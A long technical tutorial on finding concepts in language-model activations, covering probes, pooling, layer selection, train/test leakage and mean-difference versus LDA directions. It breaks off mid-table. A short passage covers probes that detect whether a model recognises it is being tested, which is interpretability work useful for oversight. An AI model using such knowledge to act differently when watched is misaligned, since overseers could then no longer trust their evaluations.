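# Finding concepts in language model activations: linear and nonlinear probes, dimensionality reduction and circuit analysis

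## What it means to find a concept in a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To make a prediction, it computes thousands of unlabeled numbers for every word, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they stand for. One common approach starts with a concept that people already have, such as truth, sentiment or fear, and checks whether the activations differ in a regular way between texts with the concept and texts without it. When they do, researchers often write that the model "represents" the concept. This can mean several things, some of them much stronger claims than others, and an experiment that supports one claim may not settle the rest. In all of them, representing fear means having information about fear, not feeling it.

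### How text becomes activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers). Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, work mostly with Llama-3-8B, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

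The vector at each token position passes through the layers in turn. Every layer contains two sublayers, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each sublayer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. With h for the vector, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

h′ = h(old) + Attention(h(old))

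h(new) = h′ + MLP(h′)

and leave out a normalisation step that mainly rescales the numbers. Because the sublayers only ever add, the residual stream after layer 13 equals the token's embedding plus thirteen attention outputs plus thirteen MLP outputs. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. A ten-token sentence in Llama-3-8B therefore yields 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers, before anyone looks inside the sublayers.

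Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys of the available positions, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. A fourth matrix maps the average back to full length so that it can be added to the residual stream. In models that generate text, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text.

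The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number (ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the longer vector are the MLP neurons.

In the sentence "The footsteps stopped outside her door", the vector for "door" at the embedding layer is the same one that the word has in a furniture catalogue. It can carry information about fear only after attention has added information from the earlier words. Abdelwahab and colleagues found this pattern when they tried to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy from the last token of short texts. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing at the embedding layer and well above it at every later layer.

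### Concepts, directions and probes

Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information" that stays identifiable across contexts, even if it has no human name. An experiment needs a narrower definition that gives a rule for sorting texts. To study ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues listed the features that determine whether a text counts as an example, then generated pairs of similar sentences. In one pair, one speaker aims to reach a million followers this year, while the other needs the followers to see something.

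Researchers usually look for a concept as a direction. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, as long as the activation, that specifies a mixture of coordinates. Early researchers looked for concepts in single neurons, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. In the residual stream, there is also no reason for a concept to line up with one coordinate, since no operation there treats individual coordinates as special.

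The dot product measures how far an activation lies along a direction. One multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose that activations had only three numbers and that the direction for fear were (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. A frightening text with the activation (2, 5, 1) then scores

0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

and a calm text with the activation (−1, 5, 0.5) scores −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2. When the direction has length 1, as here, this score is the projection of the activation onto the direction. The second coordinate is the largest number in both texts, but it has no effect because its weight is zero.

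A probe is a small model that researchers train on activations to predict whether a concept is present. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. A linear probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates, usually plus a constant, and learns the weights from labelled texts. With a constant of −1, the two texts above score 1.0 and −1.2. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns these scores into 0.73 and 0.23, and a cut-off at 0.5 classifies both texts correctly. Abdelwahab and colleagues ran their ambition probe on layer 13 of Llama-3-8B after every word of a story. Its output rose above 0.5 when the new words implied ambition and fell again once the story moved on.

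### Early history, 2016 to 2019

Probing predates the models that researchers now probe. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) introduced testing a sentence vector by predicting basic properties of the sentence from it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks, called them probes, and compared them to thermometers placed throughout the network. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, used the method to test two hypotheses about how a small recurrent network solved spelled-out sums such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))". After the word "three", the network should hold −1 if it solved each bracket separately, or 6 if it kept a running total. They trained one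 classifier for each hypothesis and found that the predictions for the running total correlated with the true values at 0.95, against 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket account. They used linear classifiers so that these would read out a result rather than compute one. Many studies of grammar in language models followed up to 2019. Researchers also began to doubt what a high score proves, and Belinkov (2021) reviewed these doubts in *Probing Classifiers*. The doubts led to the control task, in which the same probe has to learn random labels.

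### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes worked so often that their success suggested that neural networks generally represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues gave this idea its popular form in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that the papers did not all mean the same thing by it.

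In the weakest sense, finding a concept in a model's activations means that some weighted sum of an activation's components recovers the concept. This is a claim about decoding, and a linear probe tests it directly.

A stronger reading is that the concept *is* one direction, so that more fear in the text means more of one fixed vector in the activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the two readings mathematically. In its framework, an activation is a sum of representation vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and a probe vector is a list of weights that recovers one feature's strength from that sum. A feature's probe vector can differ from its representation vector. Suppose cats add (1, 0) to a two-number activation for each unit of strength, and happiness adds (1, 1). A text with cats at strength 2 and happiness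 at strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). The dot product with the cat vector gives 5, because happiness contributes 3 to the result. The weights (1, −1) give 5 − 3 = 2, the correct strength for cats.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) reaches the same distinction by a different argument. Doubling one coordinate of the activations also doubles the matching entry of a representation vector, but the matching probe weight has to halve to keep the probe's output the same. Probe weights and representation vectors, which can be added to activations, are therefore different objects, even though a computer stores both as 4,096 numbers. Emotion vectors, which researchers compute by subtracting average activations, are representation vectors.

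Some concepts are not single directions, so the strongest reading, that every concept is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and several models place numbers on a spiral when they add. The circle also shows that a concept can fit one reading but not another. A straight line can separate any one of the seven days from the other six, so a linear probe can learn to detect Monday, but no single direction captures the day of the week because the days form a cycle.

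Lee and colleagues object that the more cautious claim that *some* concepts are directions cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a failed concept was not one of the "some". They propose tying each claim to a named model, layer, concept and set of texts. They cite an experiment that shows how much the definition of the concept matters. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model of the board game Othello. On the same boards, the probes were only 62 to 75% accurate when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% accurate when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move.

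There are theoretical reasons to expect some linear structure. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can recover a linearly represented feature in one step. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, within a simplified model of language, that training on next-word prediction leads to linearly represented concepts. As Lee and colleagues point out, that result covers only the last layer before the output, whereas experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. No one has explained the mismatch. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular model represents fear linearly at layer 13, even if the hypothesis has held for sentiment.

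Making features linearly readable also requires activations with more coordinates. Suppose a model has m features, of which at most k are active in any text. Garg and colleagues show that about k² × log m coordinates are enough for linear probes to recover every feature, and that not many fewer would suffice. With nonlinear decoding, about k × log(m/k) are enough. In both cases an activation can hold far more features than it has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. But a model could in principle hold information that its activations completely determine but that no weighted sum of their coordinates recovers.

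### Four claims about fear

Claiming that a model's activations contain information about a concept is different from claiming that the information is easy to read. Claiming that the model uses the information, or that someone knows how the model computes it, goes further than either. Each of these four claims needs its own kind of test.

| Claim about "this text expresses fear" | Test that bears on it |
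|---|---|
| The information is present in the activations. | A probe of any form predicts the label on texts that it did not see in training. |
| The information is easy to read out. | A linear probe predicts the label about as well as a more flexible one does. |
| The model uses the information. | Researchers remove or change the fear representation while the model runs, and the output changes accordingly. |
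| A known circuit produces the information. | Researchers name the heads, MLPs and connections involved, and show that these produce the representation and that it fails without them. |

Finding that activations contain information about a concept shows little on its own. The tokens of a frightening story already contain everything that tells a human reader it is frightening, so the embeddings of all positions together hold that information before the first layer. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Later layers cannot add information about the input, but they can rearrange it into a form that is easier to use. In ResNet-50, an image network, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 0.99 at the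 input to 0.31 at the last block they measured.

In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the marks of student essays from the outputs of single attention heads in language models, then tested them on essay questions left out of training. Linear probes beat small neural networks on all three language models. This supports the claim that a weighted sum of activations is enough to predict much of essay quality. The activations may still hold further nonlinear information, because a neural network with 256 hidden units can closely approximate a weighted sum, so its lower score suggests that it generalized poorly to new questions.

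The gap researchers most often overlook is between reading a concept from a model's activations and the model using it. A probe shows that an activation is related to the text, but not that the activation affects the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a task with about fifty candidate answers. On the trials where the model answered incorrectly, a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer with 0.739 accuracy, so the information had reached that layer without determining the output.

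Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe finds by intervening on its activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an influential design by Elazar and colleagues: find the direction with a probe, remove it from the activations, and measure how much the model's performance changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into smaller features and compared those weighted most heavily in the probe with those to which the model's behaviour was most sensitive. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. This result covers only one probe on one model, but it shows that a direction can predict truth well and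 still consist largely of features that the model's answer does not depend on.

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. What such a claim adds to a probe's result is clearest in small models. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines transformers that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could decode how deep the nesting was, how far apart brackets were in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next destroyed it. The second result identifies both the information the transformers use and the path that information takes.

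The same step is much harder for fear in a large model. Finding one direction that changes behaviour does not rule out others. Barez and colleagues point out, for example, that a model may encode refusal across many layers and components even though a single direction can switch it on or off. Most current methods for finding circuits also explain how a model arrives at one particular token, while fear in a story builds up over many tokens.

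## Choosing the texts, token positions and layers

A probe can use any difference between its two sets of texts to tell them apart, whether or not that difference is the concept being studied. If the frightening texts in a dataset are also longer than the calm ones, a probe that detects length can score as well as one that detects fear. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the texts, token positions and layer that researchers choose before fitting the probe, and on how they split the texts into training and test sets.

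### What the texts control

The strictest design is a contrast pair whose two texts differ in one word or phrase, such as "She opened the letter and trembled" and "She opened the letter and smiled". Topic, length and sentence structure match, so a probe cannot use them to tell the texts apart. It can still use the changed word, and if "trembled" appears only in frightening texts, the probe may detect trembling rather than fear. In *POOLBENCH*, Agarwal (2026) built similar pairs from real passages for seven concepts, including hedging and causation, using rules to delete or replace the words that mark each concept. The two texts in a pair could differ in length by at most 25 tokens.

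Abdelwahab and colleagues matched sentence structure instead of exact words. They took 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new texts modelled on a template, one with the concept and one without. A prompted classifier then relabelled every text, and they kept only pairs with opposite labels. No single word determines the label in these pairs, but vocabulary is still informative about it. A probe detected ambition with 87% accuracy from the average of the token embeddings, before any layer had added context.

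Researchers can also have a model write stories that convey a concept without naming it, as Anthropic did to obtain texts for the emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe trained on such stories can't rely on the word "afraid", but it may learn the settings instead of the emotions if most frightening stories take place at night and most happy ones at weddings. To prevent this, researchers can use the same list of topics when requesting stories for each emotion.

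The instruction that elicits a story is another confound. When researchers record activations while the model writes, attention can carry information about a word such as "fear" from the instruction to every later position. Running the finished story through the model without the instruction prevents this, though the story may keep stylistic traces of its prompt. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that such subtle patterns may remain in their pairs.

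Natural text lacks the patterns that a generator introduces, and it often comes with human labels, such as star ratings on reviews. But its topic, source, format and length can all vary with the label. *CG-Probes* (2026) grades patients' questions on three scales, and notes that questions about liver metastases separate trivially from questions about parking on every scale, so a probe could predict the grade from the topic. It therefore pairs each question with a higher-graded variant on the same topic. PoolBench does not match its examples this way for academic tone, where the positives are abstracts of scientific papers and the negatives are Reddit posts. The last-token probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.997, but a probe that only distinguished abstracts from Reddit posts would have scored as well. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one,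 so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

When the format of a text is correlated with its label, researchers can add examples with the missing combinations of format and label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In the usual data, test prompts look like benchmark questions and deployment prompts look like casual chat, and probes reach nearly 100% accuracy through format alone. The paper adds casually worded tests and benchmark-style deployment prompts, so format no longer predicts the label.

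Wording is harder to balance. *PRISM* (2026) rechecks a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem trained to detect test awareness in Qwen3-32B's reasoning, with a reported accuracy of 95.1%. A classifier given only which words each sentence contained reached 96.5%, relying most on "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it detects more than those words, though it may.

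*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which capabilities a query calls for, and tests them on queries with misleading surface cues to estimate how much wording contributes to their accuracy. The probes' accuracy fell from 94.0% on ordinary queries to 60.5% on the misleading ones, while a classifier based on words alone fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. Wording probably accounts for a good part of the probes' ordinary score, but they still beat the word-based classifier by 22 points on the misleading queries.

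A simpler safeguard is the hard negative, a text on the same topic that lacks the concept. For references to the data format JSON, *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tests on code that manipulates data structures but never mentions JSON. For fear, a hard negative could be a story set in a dark house where nobody is afraid.

### Which tokens to read

A 400-token text has 400 activation vectors at each layer, but most probes take a single vector as input. Pooling reduces the 400 vectors to one. Last-token pooling keeps the final token's vector, mean pooling averages all the vectors, and max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens.

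If a two-token text has the activations (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the last token's activation is (−1, 3), the mean is (1, 1) and the coordinate-wise maximum is (3, 3). With probe weights (1, 1), each token scores 2. The mean also scores 2, because the weighted sum of the averaged activations always equals the average of the tokens' scores. The maximum scores 6 because it combines coordinates from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed.

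The last token's activation can draw on the whole text, whereas the mean over tokens favours concepts that are present throughout a passage, as Balasubramanian and Feizi note, and dilutes those that appear briefly. Abdelwahab and colleagues saw both effects. On texts of a few sentences, the mean beat the last token at most layers. In the longer stories, the latest token's activation tracked ambition as it came and went, but a running mean did not, because only two of the 32 sentences expressed ambition.

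Max pooling can preserve a brief, strong signal, but it is sensitive to outliers. Evidence on how well it works is mixed. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while max pooling worked best for social and governance content. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that max pooling did worse than the last token for truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. However, they had computed their directions from last-token activations, which favours the last token in this comparison.

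PoolBench, from August 2026, compares 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models. It contains 37,693 passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long. For each concept, Agarwal trained a logistic-regression probe on four fifths of about 1,400 passages, scored the remaining fifth, and rotated until every passage had a score. These are the average AUCs for six of the rules in Agarwal:

| Pooling rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | All three |
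|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (average of four chunk averages) | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| One random token | 0.766 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

Agarwal recommends hierarchical pooling, which ranks first, and reports that using the last token is significantly worse. The first-place ranking is hard to accept. Hierarchical pooling cuts a passage into four equal chunks, averages each one, and averages the results, which gives exactly the plain mean when the length is a multiple of four and very nearly the mean otherwise. Yet on the benchmark, for conditionality (the use of "if" and similar constructions) in Llama, hierarchical pooling scores 0.492 and the mean scores 0.416. The definition cannot produce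 such a gap, so the code probably does something else. Two other rules are both defined as taking the first token, but they score 0.50 and 0.66.

The paper also claims that hierarchical pooling beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on every concept of medium difficulty. Its detailed results for Llama contradict this on two of those concepts, where the last token leads by 0.934 to 0.898 (film-review sentiment) and by 0.693 to 0.492 (conditionality). On average, the last token, the mean and a single random token score within 0.006 of one another, but the gap can be much larger for an individual concept, such as sentiment in Llama, where the last token beats the mean by 0.056.

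Agarwal also trained a small two-layer neural network (an MLP) on the same mean-pooled activations. On Llama and Gemma, it beat the linear probe by at least the preset margin of 0.03 on six concepts: frustration, film-review sentiment, toxicity, deference, legal formality and negation. But the paper also lists legal formality and negation among the concepts on which the MLP did worse, so support for a nonlinear advantage is consistent on only four of the 17 concepts.

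A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token. The attention probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) weights tokens much as an attention head does, but with one trained query vector, and classifies the weighted average. This should help when the signal appears in only a few tokens of a long text, but it adds parameters to fit.

### Which layer to read

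The best layer depends on how much the model has to compute before a concept becomes readable. A concept that a single word reveals can be readable at that word from the earliest layers, while one that depends on how several sentences fit together becomes readable only in later layers. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, the probes of Abdelwahab and colleagues reached 81% accuracy at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. The final layers also turn activations into a next-token prediction, which may make a concept harder to read if it has little bearing on the next token. The pooling rule also affects which layer is best, since the advantage of averaging over tokens rather than using the last one shrank in deeper layers.

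Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they pick it on the test set, the reported score includes luck. Suppose that all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 80% and that the test set has 200 texts. Measured accuracy then varies around 80% with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent measurements will lie about two standard deviations above the true value, at nearly 86%. Neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it doesn't go away.

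The remedy is to choose the layer on a separate validation set, or before seeing any results. Sadeghi and Becker fixed theirs in advance at about 44% of each model's depth. In a sweep over ten depths, the AUC at that layer, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best in every model. Agarwal chose one of three candidate layers per model by the average over all 17 concepts. Luck has little effect on a choice made this way, but it can miss the best layer for any one concept. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) avoids the choice by learning weights over layers as well as tokens.

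### Holding out groups instead of sentences

A probe's test texts must be independent of its training texts to show whether the probe generalises. They are not independent if researchers split contrast pairs by randomly assigning each sentence, rather than each pair, to one of the two sets. Suppose each activation consists of three numbers. The first is 0.5 for fear and −0.5 for calm, the second is 4 if the text is about a letter, and the third is 4 if it is about a dog.

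| | Frightening | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | (0.5, 4, 0) | (−0.5, 4, 0) |
| Dog | (0.5, 0, 4) | (−0.5, 0, 4) |

A random split might put the frightening letter text and the calm dog text in the training set. Subtracting the calm example from the frightening one gives a simple probe direction:

(0.5, 4, 0) − (−0.5, 0, 4) = (1, 4, −4)

A positive score means fear. In the test set, the calm letter text scores −0.5 + 16 = 15.5 and the frightening dog text scores 0.5 − 16 = −15.5, so the probe gets both wrong. It has learned that letters are frightening and dogs are calm. If the researchers keep pairs together and train on the two letter texts, the direction is

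(0.5, 4, 0) − (−0.5, 4, 0) = (1, 0, 0)

The topic cancels, and the probe classifies both dog texts correctly. With hundreds of pairs, many topics would cancel even under a random split, but a probe with 4,096 weights can still memorise details of individual pairs.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of examples, one where a supplied passage conflicts with what the model remembers and one where it does not. At layer 8, a random split, which could separate pairs, gave an accuracy of 0.244, far below chance, while a split that kept pairs together gave 0.56. The best layer reached about 0.88, so the leaky scores could not have been used to choose a layer either.

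The same leak would explain the lowest scores in PoolBench. Causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality average between 0.39 and 0.41, about 0.1 below the chance level of 0.5. All four concepts use paired passages. A random five-way split would put the partners of about 80% of the test passages in the training set, and Agarwal's account of the procedure does not mention keeping pairs together. Agarwal calls the scores near chance and concludes that the chosen layers barely represent these concepts, but that would not explain why the scores are consistently below 0.5.

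Leakage can also raise a score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports both effects in probes that predict which of two replies people prefer. One probe took single replies as input, 74% of which had their partner in the training set, and scored 21.75%. The other took the difference Δ between the two replies' activations and scored 84.5%. Its data included each difference twice, as Δ with one label and as −Δ with the opposite label. For a linear probe with weights w and no constant, w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ), so if the probe classifies a training example correctly, it also correctly classifies that example's mirror image in the test set.

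This can also happen when the texts don't come in pairs. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained a probe for hallucinations on questions about scientists. With a random split of the questions, the probe could learn which scientists the model tends to get wrong, and its AUC on Llama was 0.904. When no scientist appeared in both the training and test sets, the AUC fell to 0.765, and the drops on Mistral and Qwen were of similar size.

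Researchers should therefore split the data by whatever related texts have in common, such as a topic, template, person or source. *CG-Probes* assigns every topic cluster to a single set. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps both texts of a pair in the same set and uses only the training set to compute the constants for rescaling activations. Even then, texts generated by the same model can share patterns across the sets. Abdelwahab and colleagues caution that their test accuracy may not carry over to truly new data, because one model wrote all their examples. Testing on texts from another source would address this.

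Grouping doesn't always change the result much. In the data that *PRISM* rechecked, 676 of 1,370 test examples had their partner in the training set, yet the word-based classifier's score fell only from 96.5% to 96.0% when pairs were kept together and duplicates were removed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trains probes on positions within long sequences from random processes, where neighbouring positions are nearly alike. The probes explained a median of 0.986 of the variance on randomly chosen test positions and 0.976 on entirely new sequences. For one process, though, the random split hid a steady decline in the probes' accuracy as a parameter of the process increased.

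## Mean-difference directions and linear classifiers

After collecting one activation for each labelled text, researchers need a rule to turn the two sets of activations into a direction. Three common rules are the mean difference, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Papers call the results of all three "linear probes", but the rules optimise different things and can produce very different directions from the same texts.

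### Three ways to compute a direction

The mean difference is the simplest. With μ₁ for the average activation on texts with the concept and μ₀ for the average on texts without it,

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Researchers classify a text by taking the dot product of its activation h with δ and comparing the score with a cut-off, usually midway between the scores of the two class averages. The direction δ captures how the average activation changes with the concept, but not how much activations vary within each class. Computing δ involves no penalty to tune and works even when there are fewer texts than activation coordinates.

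Estimating the mean difference δ accurately still takes a fair number of texts. If the coordinates have an average variance of 1 within each class, the error in δ has an expected squared length of 2d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of texts per class. For 4,096 coordinates and 100 texts per class this is 82, so the error has a length of about 9. If the true difference also had length 9, the cosine between the estimated and true directions would be only about 0.7 (1 means they coincide, 0 that they are perpendicular). With 1,000 texts per class, the cosine would be about 0.95.

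Logistic regression aims at correct predictions. It gives each text a probability p = sigmoid(w · h + b) and picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest. The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Because logistic regression uses every training activation and not just the two averages, it can find a direction that separates the classes better than δ does, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

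The last term, λ‖w‖², is a regularisation term that penalises large weights. With 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred texts, some set of weights nearly always separates the training texts perfectly. Without a penalty, making w longer then keeps lowering the loss, and its direction drifts towards the maximum-margin separator, which leaves the widest gap between the closest examples of the two classes. A handful of borderline texts can determine that direction, so researchers choose λ using validation texts.

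LDA starts from the mean difference and corrects it for the noise within the classes. The matrix Σ holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair, computed after subtracting each text's own class average. The direction is

w = Σ⁻¹δ

The weights Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within each class, maximise the squared gap between the two average scores relative to the variance of the scores within a class. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUC. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds the same direction in this case, given unlimited data. Their proof first transforms the activations by Σ^(−1/2), which makes both classes spherical. The noise is then equal in every direction, so the best weights point along the transformed mean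 difference. In the original coordinates, this direction is Σ⁻¹δ.

In practice Σ is hard to estimate. For 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer texts than coordinates it has no inverse at all. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the direction approaches δ, so the mean difference is the limit of ever stronger regularisation. Very small values cause trouble when texts are scarce. As Sadeghi and Becker show, the formula then keeps only the part of δ along which training texts of the same class do not vary at all. New texts will vary there, so the apparent lack of noise comes from the small sample.

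### An example with correlated noise

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Frightening texts average (2, 0) and calm texts average (0, 0). In both classes, each coordinate has variance 1 and the covariance between the two coordinates is 0.8. The second coordinate might track how dramatic the prose is, which varies equally in both classes. The first might respond to both fear and dramatic prose.

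When the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread,

AUC = Φ(gap between the average scores / (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean difference is (2, 0), which amounts to scoring each text by its first coordinate. The gap is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the AUC is Φ(1.41), about 0.92.

For LDA, inverting Σ and multiplying by (2, 0) gives (5.56, −4.44), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The gap between the average scores is still 2, because the second coordinate has the same average in both classes. The variance of the score is

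1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

so the standard deviation falls to 0.6, and the AUC rises to Φ(2.36), about 0.99. A regularised version with λ = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4) and an AUC of 0.975.

The second weight improves the score by cancelling noise. For example, a calm but dramatic text might have the activation (1.6, 2). Its first coordinate is above the cut-off of 1, so the mean difference classifies it as frightening. The second coordinate shows that drama probably accounts for the high value, and the LDA score of 1.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 0 puts the text on the calm side. The second coordinate carries no information about fear on its own, despite its large weight, so the weights don't show where fear is stored.

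The correction depends on the noise staying the same. If the two coordinates were uncorrelated in a new set of texts, the variance of the LDA score would be 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 and its AUC would drop to 0.87, while the AUC of the mean difference would stay at 0.92. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the covariance correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements.

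### Reading directions and writing directions

Neuroscientists met this problem before language model researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against treating a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the sensors get weights of 1 and −1 even though the second contains no brain signal. In another example, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

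They separate two kinds of vector. An extraction filter is a list of weights that recovers a signal from the measurements, and an activation pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. This is the same distinction as the one between probe vectors and representation vectors in work on the linear representation hypothesis. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to

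Σ_all × w

where Σ_all is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. In the example above, with equal numbers of frightening and calm texts, Σ_all has variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Multiplying it by the LDA weights gives

(2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8) = (1.36, 0)

which points along the mean difference again. Sadeghi and Becker show that this holds for LDA in general. Researchers who decode brain recordings still use the conversion, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. It can't repair a bad filter, however. Haufe and colleagues point out that the pattern is correct only if the method that produced the filter separated the signal correctly.

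Filters and patterns coincide when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in real data. Papers on language models sometimes assume that they match. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) fits linear probes for relations such as "above" by least squares, and states that the weights approximate the difference between class averages. With enough data, least squares gives the inverse covariance multiplied by that difference, so the approximation fails whenever the noise is correlated as in the example.

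The distinction matters most when researchers want to change a concept. To make a calm activation resemble a frightening one, they would naturally add (2, 0), the average difference between the classes. Adding twice the LDA direction would instead move the average calm text to (2, −1.6). The first coordinate would then be typical of a frightening text, but the second would be far too low. Frightening texts with a first coordinate of 2 average 0 on the second, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 because the two coordinates vary together, so −1.6 is 2.7 standard deviations below their average. The direction that best detects fear would thus move the activation into a region where the model's activations seldom lie. Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether this weakens the effect on behaviour, because that depends on how later layers use the two coordinates.

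### Marks and Tegmark on true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark ran an early comparison of this kind in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They trained probes on the activations of three Llama-2 models for simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". Their worry, as in the example, was that if the directions for truth and an unrelated feature are not perpendicular, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference. On statements from other datasets, the mean difference was about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13B and 70B models, but less accurate in the 7B model.

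They then asked the models to label Spanish-to-English translations as true or false, and added each direction to the models' activations on false statements. The scores below measure how far this moved the answers towards "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones.

| Training texts | 13B, logistic | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic | 70B, mean difference |
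|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

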